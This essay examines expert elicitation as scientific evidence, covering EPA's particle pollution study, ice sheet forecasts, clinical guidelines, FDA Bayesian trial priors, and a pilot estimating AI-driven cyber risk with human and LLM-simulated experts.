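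The team tested how carefully a reviewer would check the estimates for the case without AI. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. Other elicitations could copy this clever check, but it involved only one reviewer and three planted errors, and it didn't cover the estimates for the case with AI, which are much harder to judge.

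*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the procedure to nine scenarios. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts judged only one of the scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. That scenario alone could require up to 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds.

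The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of the difference arises because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, and another gave the same answer for every task, which suggests that some experts had trouble with the questions.

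The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the others' views seriously. The correlation between distance and width ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. This measures how experts respond to disagreement but can't show who was right, since the whole group might be wrong.

### Simulated experts

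For all nine scenarios, the team asked a language model to play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. In the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the increase in total damage calculated from the human answers was more than ten times the increase calculated from the model's. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, probably in part because one model produced all their answers.

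Calculated damage was higher with the AI of 2025 than without it in seven of the nine scenarios and lower in the other two. It fell in those two partly because the simulated experts thought that AI tools might get in the way of capable attackers, which lowered some estimates slightly. They also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the lopsided ones the team had used for attacks without AI. Removing a long upper tail lowers the mean, so the calculated damage fell even where the best guess had hardly changed. Part of the drop therefore came from the shape of the distributions, not from a judgment that AI makes some attacks less dangerous.

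The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. It presents them as a starting point, so that experts can see where they disagree.

### Whether anyone can predict AI risk

Morgan's first condition is only partly met here. Security specialists know how attacks work, and some have watched many attacks succeed or fail, so they can plausibly judge whether a tool that finds software flaws would help with a particular step. How many criminals will adopt such a tool and how defenders will react depend on human behaviour, where Morgan doubts that predictive expertise exists. The nine experts also disagreed most on these questions. The team's models mostly leave out improvements in defence.

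The experts had no seed questions, and there are few data on the damage that AI has already caused. Criminals don't publish their failed attempts, and many victims keep quiet. In 2022, experts and superforecasters both underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks by 2025, though benchmark scores are arguably easier to forecast than damage because they are published.

Murray and colleagues propose testing experts' estimates by registering the experts' predictions before controlled experiments in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. If the experts predicted the difference between the groups well, their estimates for similar steps would deserve more trust. Changes in the number of attacks would be a weaker test, because the models, the attackers and the defences all change at once.

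### What the critics objected to

| | Fine particles | Ice sheets | AI and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence available to the experts | Long studies of large populations | Measurements of recent change, and incomplete models | Security experience, and few data on AI's effect |
| Test of the experts | None, because EPA found no suitable question | Seed questions | None against outcomes |
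| What elicitation added | Doubts that the studies' confidence intervals left out | An upper tail that standard models missed | Explicit assumptions about how test scores become damage |
| What critics rejected | The averaging in the pilot | The pooled high-end figure and the fitted shapes | The exact numbers, which the team itself advises against using |
| Official use | Benefit estimates for air quality rules | A separate low-confidence projection by the IPCC | Proposed for setting limits on acceptable risk |

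In the particle pollution and ice sheet cases, scientific critics mostly accepted the individual experts' judgments. Frey, and later de Vries and van de Wal, criticized what the analysts did with those judgments. EPA's 2026 policy change is a different kind of objection, about whether to publish a dollar figure at all while the uncertainty is large. For AI, the doubt is about the judgments themselves, and whether they contain much information about the quantity being estimated.

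De Vries and van de Wal could calculate a rival figure because they had each expert's answers. Readers of the AI pilot can see the gap between the two groups because the team published each person's estimates. If either elicitation team had released only a combined curve, outsiders would have had to accept or reject it as a whole.

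## The argument over whether elicited judgement is evidence

A reader who has every expert's probability distribution, as de Vries and van de Wal had for the ice sheets, must still decide how much weight to give those distributions relative to a measurement. Statisticians, risk analysts and doctors have given different answers, partly because they mean different things by "evidence".

### Judgement in all of science

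A session on expert opinion at the American Statistical Association's October 2017 symposium on statistical inference led to a joint statement. In *The Role of Expert Judgment in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making*, Brownstein, Louis and colleagues (2019) hold that every stage of scientific inquiry involves subjectivity, but "objectivity is nevertheless the fundamental goal". They say scientists should therefore base their judgements on evidence and careful reasoning, and remove sources of bias where they can.

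O'Hagan, who helped write the statement, applies it to elicitation in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*. He accepts that an elicited distribution is subjective, but calls it scientific if the facilitator follows a protocol that guards against known biases and keeps a record that lets readers decide how far to adopt the result.

Clinical trials support the claim that judgement is everywhere in science. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* points out that even in a conventional trial with no prior distribution, someone has to guess the response rates before deciding how many patients to recruit. Suppose 20% of patients recover without a drug. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the usual formula calls for about 135 patients per group if the designers expect 35% to recover with the drug, and about 290 if they expect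 30%. Such trials are still considered scientific, even though their size depends on a judgement.

But a wrong guess does less harm in trial design. If the true figure is 30% and the designers planned for 35%, the trial may be too small to detect the effect, but its estimate still comes from the patients. When the judgement is itself the input, as with a chemical's toxicity, any error in it carries into the answer. The use of judgement in ordinary science therefore shows that subjectivity alone doesn't disqualify an elicited distribution, but not how much weight the distribution deserves.

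O'Hagan also argues that elicitation, though expensive, almost always costs much less than experiments that would give information of the same content and quality. This argument assumes that the experts know as much as their distributions imply, an assumption Cooke wants to test.

### Data only after a test

In 1991 Cooke set out four conditions that expert judgement must meet to count as scientific data, and Colson and Cooke repeat them. Accountability means reviewers can see the answers and repeat the calculations. Neutrality means the method encourages experts to state what they believe, which is why Cooke cares about proper scoring rules. Fairness means the analyst doesn't favour any expert before seeing the results. Empirical control means observations could show the judgements to be wrong.

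Colson and Cooke say that validating elicited judgement means asking whether the numbers reflect the expert's beliefs and whether those beliefs reflect reality. Nobody can measure the first, because elicitation is the only way to learn the beliefs, but analysts can measure the second wherever they have data to compare with the answers. Colson and Cooke contrast experts tested in this way with pundits and high-level committees, who ask the public to trust their credentials rather than a record of accurate predictions.

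A SHELF workshop can be open, neutral and fair, but it normally includes no test against observation. O'Hagan objects that the evidence for the Classical Model comes from predicting the answers to seed questions, not the quantities of interest. He also thinks it unwise to rely on 5% and 95% quantiles, which people judge badly. The first objection is correct, but it applies more strongly to SHELF, which normally has no test even on related questions. The second is a reason to ask experts for different quantiles.

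Cooke's standard is hard to apply where nobody can write a good seed question, as EPA found with fine particles. Taken strictly, the standard would not count twelve specialists' views on deaths from fine particles as data, however much the specialists knew. Morgan is more lenient and accepts elicited distributions as an addition to other evidence, provided that some people have predictive knowledge of the subject.

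### Opinion and evidence in medicine

Medicine has had a version of this dispute for decades, because panels of doctors write guidelines on treatments that nobody has tested properly. In 1979 a Canadian task force ranked expert opinion as the lowest level of evidence, and some rankings still include it. Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman (2019), in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, argue that expert opinion doesn't belong in these rankings.

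Schünemann and colleagues define evidence as facts, actual or asserted, used to support a conclusion. A surgeon who says he operated on 100 patients with prostate cancer and none died of it is giving evidence. If he says the operation works, he is giving an opinion. They recommend that guideline panels collect the first kind of statement on structured forms before meeting, appraise it as they would a published case series, and make it public. The panel can then draw its own conclusion. They expect this approach to reduce the weight given to experts' views.

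They tried it in a guideline on catastrophic antiphospholipid syndrome, a rare clotting disorder. The experts reported how many patients they had seen and estimated the size of each treatment's effect. The panel rated the certainty of the result as very low. The example also shows how hard it is to separate evidence from judgement. The number of patients is a report, but estimating a treatment's effect means judging what would have happened to the same patients without it. The experts were doing a rough version of the elicitation that the article sets apart from evidence, without being asked how unsure they were.

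Others also questioned the distinction. Forsyth (2019), in *What is opinion and what is evidence?*, a letter from a retired paediatrician, starts from the idea that the best clinicians have reliable judgement as well as knowledge. A reply on the journal's website defined evidence as "facts in context", which makes interpretation part of evidence. Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2019), in *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines*, call it misguided to separate evidence-based guidelines from consensus-based ones, because both need consensus. For example, if a chemotherapy prolongs life only slightly and has severe side effects, a panel must still agree on whether the gain is worth the harm, however good the trials. But this argument concerns the recommendation, and does not support a number that experts supply in place of a trial.

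Clinical guidelines use the term "expert opinion" loosely. *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?* examined 2,390 recommendations in 69 guidelines and found that 907 were labelled "expert opinion". The guidelines gave no reason for the label in 91% of cases. The evidence they cited came most often from studies of a different question, and 40% of it came from randomised trials. A doctor can't tell from the label alone whether a recommendation rests on a hunch or on a cautious extension of a good trial.

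An elicited distribution is an opinion by Schünemann's definition. But it is also a fact that a particular expert, having read the literature, gave that distribution, and this fact can support a conclusion. How strongly it does so depends on what the expert would have said if the conclusion were false. Suppose a toxicologist judges chemicals before anyone tests them, and she says "harmful" for 80% of those that prove harmful and 30% of those that prove harmless. That verdict is then 2.7 times as probable for a harmful chemical as for a harmless one, and it should raise a 50% probability of harm to 73%. If she said "harmful" for 80% of both kinds, her verdict would not be evidence of harm, even if she sincerely believed it.

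Morris's proposal to treat experts like instruments uses the same reasoning. It supports Cooke's view that a track record matters, because the 80% and the 30% need some basis. It doesn't support the stricter view that an untested judgement has no value as evidence. An uncalibrated thermometer still gives some information about the temperature, though its user should allow for a large error.

### Choosing the panel

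EPA's white paper warns that the experts in an elicitation are not a random sample. The organisers pick people who together cover the range of credible views, so the share of the panel that holds a view doesn't estimate its share among scientists. Yet with equal weighting, the pooled probability depends on that share. Suppose nine of ten experts are 99% sure that a pollutant kills, and the tenth is 35% sure. The linear pool, which here is the plain average of their probabilities, gives 93%. If the organisers had picked seven experts with the first view and three with the second, it would have given 80% on the same evidence.

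O'Hagan's rule against inviting people with very fixed opinions protects the discussion. It may also exclude the best-informed dissenter, unless the organisers ask for a written opinion, as he suggests. The Classical Model can give less weight to experts who state their uncertainty badly, whether they are sceptics or believers, but no weighting can add a view that nobody on the panel holds.

In the US, a federal agency may need approval from the White House budget office before it asks more than nine people identical questions. EPA's white paper therefore suggests that, after considering the importance of the study and the range of views it needs, an agency may find it expedient to use no more than nine experts.

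Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because the people who know a subject best have often built careers on one side of it. Schünemann and colleagues count intellectual interests, such as an expert's own publications, alongside financial ones. EPA's white paper says organisers must choose experts free of conflicts and of any appearance of partiality. The UK's health reference case, by Bojke and colleagues, is less strict and advises minimising and recording conflicts and including some experts who had no part in designing the exercise, since an entirely unbiased expert may not exist.

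Seed questions give little protection against conflicts of interest. An expert who consults for a manufacturer can answer ten questions about other products honestly, earn a high weight, and then slant the one answer that affects the client. An audit trail is a better safeguard. EPA's task force would publish the experts' names and let their individual answers stay anonymous, but keep a full record for auditors and peer reviewers. An auditor could then check whether the conflicted expert's answers differed from the others, which a reader of SHELF's published forms cannot do.

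### Counting the same study twice

Experts get much of their knowledge from published studies, so an analyst who combines an expert's distribution with those studies may count the same data twice. Suppose 14 of 40 patients responded to a drug in an early study, and an expert who knows nothing else gives a distribution that matches this result. Its 90% interval extends about 12 percentage points either side of 35%. If the analyst uses that distribution as a prior and updates it with the same 40 patients, the calculation counts each patient twice, and the interval shrinks to about 9 points either side without any new data.

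EPA's task force advises analysts to ask experts only about the parts of the uncertainty that data can't adequately describe. That is easier for a quantity with separable parts, such as the Horizon 2035 formula, than for one where the purpose is to get the experts' reading of the studies. In the second case, the analyst can use the elicited distribution in place of the studies but shouldn't treat it as an additional source alongside them. Reports of unpublished patients, which Schünemann and colleagues collect, largely avoid this double counting, though two doctors at one hospital may describe the same patient.

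The review *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers disagree about showing experts earlier results. Some fear that experts will treat the elicitation as a test in which they must match the evidence dossier. Their judgements would then only summarise the documents they were sent. Others think that a worked example reduces bias, and the reviewers regard training as essential. A facilitator can check whether experts are just matching the dossier by asking each one where and why their answer departs from the studies.

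### Whether a second panel would agree

Scientists expect experiments to be repeatable. EPA's white paper treats the reproducibility of an elicitation mainly as a question of documentation and peer review, and says reviewers should judge the process without second-guessing the experts' numbers. An outsider with a good record can repeat the calculation, but would need a new panel to repeat the judgement.

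Two panels would differ by chance alone. If the medians of all qualified experts have a standard deviation s, the difference between the averages of two randomly chosen panels of five has a standard deviation of √(2/5) × s, or about 0.6s. For panels of twelve, it is about 0.4s. In EPA's 2006 study of fine particles, the twelve medians ran from 0.7% to 1.6%, which suggests an s of about 0.3 percentage points. The averages of two panels of five would then typically differ by nearly 0.2 points, or almost 2,000 deaths a year in a region where a million adults die annually.

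This calculation assumes random selection and no discussion, and discussion can widen the differences between panels' estimates. In SaferAI's five-person pilot, the gap between the two groups' average estimates grew from 18 percentage points before discussion to 25 after. Comparisons between years, such as EPA's panels of 2004 and 2006 or the wind surveys of 2015 and 2020, can't isolate the effect of changing the panel either, because the evidence changed too.

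A proper test would assign experts at random to several panels and give every panel the same target question and dossier. O'Hagan says people have considered experiments with real experts impractical, and calls this a neglected area of research. Hemming and colleagues' reef study, with its eight randomly formed groups, suggests such a test is feasible.

O'Hagan holds that two panels with different knowledge may reasonably reach different distributions. That is true of beliefs, but a planner has to build for one number and needs to know how much it depends on who was available for the panel. Agreement between panels wouldn't prove them right, either. Most of the 163 wind experts consulted in 2015 made the same mistake, and a second panel chosen that year would probably have made it too.

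### Smooth curves and thin knowledge

Software will fit a smooth curve to any three numbers, even if they are guesses. EPA's task force says that an elicitation may not be worthwhile if the data are too sparse for experts to form judgements. This is hard to recognise in practice, because experts rarely volunteer that they have no basis for an answer.

Bayesians reply that the width of the distribution already represents ignorance, so an expert who knows little should give a wide one. This works only as well as experts can judge their own ignorance, and in the York game students were overconfident when the evidence was weak.

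Schünemann and colleagues rate the reliability of an estimate separately from the estimate itself. Their panel used GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, and judged the certainty of the experts' figures to be "very low". Such a rating can give readers information that a single probability cannot. One doctor may give a patient a 35% chance of responding because 3,500 of 10,000 earlier patients did, and another because 35% feels about right. Results from ten new patients should hardly change the first doctor's estimate but might change the second's a great deal.

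Drug statisticians express this difference as an effective sample size, the number of patients whose results would carry as much information as the prior. For a beta distribution, it is simply the sum of the two parameters. The beta that *bayprior* fitted to a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.10 has parameters 7.61 and 14.14, so it counts as about 22 patients. If 8 of 40 patients in a new trial then respond, the combined estimate is

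(7.61 + 8) / (21.75 + 40) = 0.25,

compared with 0.20 from the trial alone. The figure of 22 gives reviewers a concrete question to put to the experts: do they really know as much as they would learn from watching 22 such patients? It measures how much knowledge they claim, and their reasons or their record have to show whether they have it.

### What official bodies accept

The official positions differ more over how elicited judgements may be used and whether anyone has to test the experts than over how to run an elicitation.

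| Body | What the elicited distribution may do | Main conditions | Test against known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA task force | Stand in for missing data, without being equal to them | A balanced panel free of conflicts, full records, peer review of the process | Left to the designers |
| EFSA | Supply uncertain inputs to food safety assessments | A documented protocol: Sheffield, Cooke or Delphi | Only under Cooke's protocol |
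| UK health reference case | Fill gaps in cost-effectiveness models | At least five experts, private answers first, equal weights, written reasons | Not required |
| National Academies | Inform estimates of the social cost of carbon | The Classical Model | Required by the method |
| FDA draft guidance | Help decide how far to rely on earlier data | Early consultation, a plan fixed in advance | The new trial's own results |

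The white paper from EPA's task force calls elicitation a "powerful and legitimate tool" but says it should not replace research that the agency could do in time. It also says analysts must label which results come from experiments and which from experts, as the National Academies urged in 2002. The paper is advice and not official agency policy.

In a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund, 23 relied on expert judgement. Bojke and colleagues found little evidence to favour one elicitation method over another, so most of the requirements in their UK reference case concern openness and consistency. Analysts must document and justify every choice, and may adjust the experts' answers to make them coherent but not to reduce disagreement. Bojke and colleagues allow performance weights in some settings outside the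 reference case, but find it hard to see how anyone would produce the scores in health care. The comparison of five protocols by Soares, Colson and colleagues, written for a task force of the health economics society ISPOR, also leaves the choice of protocol to the user.

The National Academies came closest to Cooke's position. According to Colson and Cooke, a 2017 report recommended the Classical Model for work on the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Some of that damage will occur centuries from now, so seed questions can test the experts only on quantities much nearer in time.

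### Experts' judgements in drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs mainly on trial results, and its 2026 draft for public comment, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, gives expert judgement a small role. It lists expert guidelines and consensus opinions among possible sources for a prior, but says the information should typically come from records of individual patients. Other sources may need extra work, but data from earlier trials usually meet the agency's quality standard. For example, the main analysis of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infection that the agency approved in 2022, drew its prior from an earlier trial of the same product.

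The draft suggests a formal elicitation only for deciding how much to borrow from earlier data. For example, a company testing a drug in children may have good results in adults, and someone has to judge how relevant those are. Before the elicitation, the company must consult the agency and fix the procedure. It must also report the prior's effective sample size and rerun the analysis with other reasonable priors.

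One way to use the experts' answer is a mixture prior. Suppose the experts put a 70% probability on the adult results being relevant to children. If they are, the children's trial should show an improvement of 10 points on a symptom scale, with a standard deviation of 3. The other 30% goes to a vague distribution centred on no improvement, with a standard deviation of 15. Bayes' theorem then revises the weights once the trial reports:

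| Improvement seen in the children's trial | Revised probability that the adult results are relevant |
|---|---|
| 9 points | 93% |
| 0 points | 4% |

The experts' 70% therefore matters most when the trial result is unclear, and a clear result largely overrides it. O'Hagan's documented judgement and Cooke's test against observation work together here, because the trial tests the judgement within a few years.

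The protection is weaker in rare diseases, where a trial may have too few patients to contradict a confident prior. Those are also the trials for which companies most need outside information. Laura Morgan and colleagues reviewed 41 publications on elicited priors for clinical trials and found no formal framework designed for eliciting them. More than half used some version of SHELF. Almost every guideline recommends training the experts, but while 12 of the 14 publications on rare diseases reported doing so, only 10 of the other 27 did.
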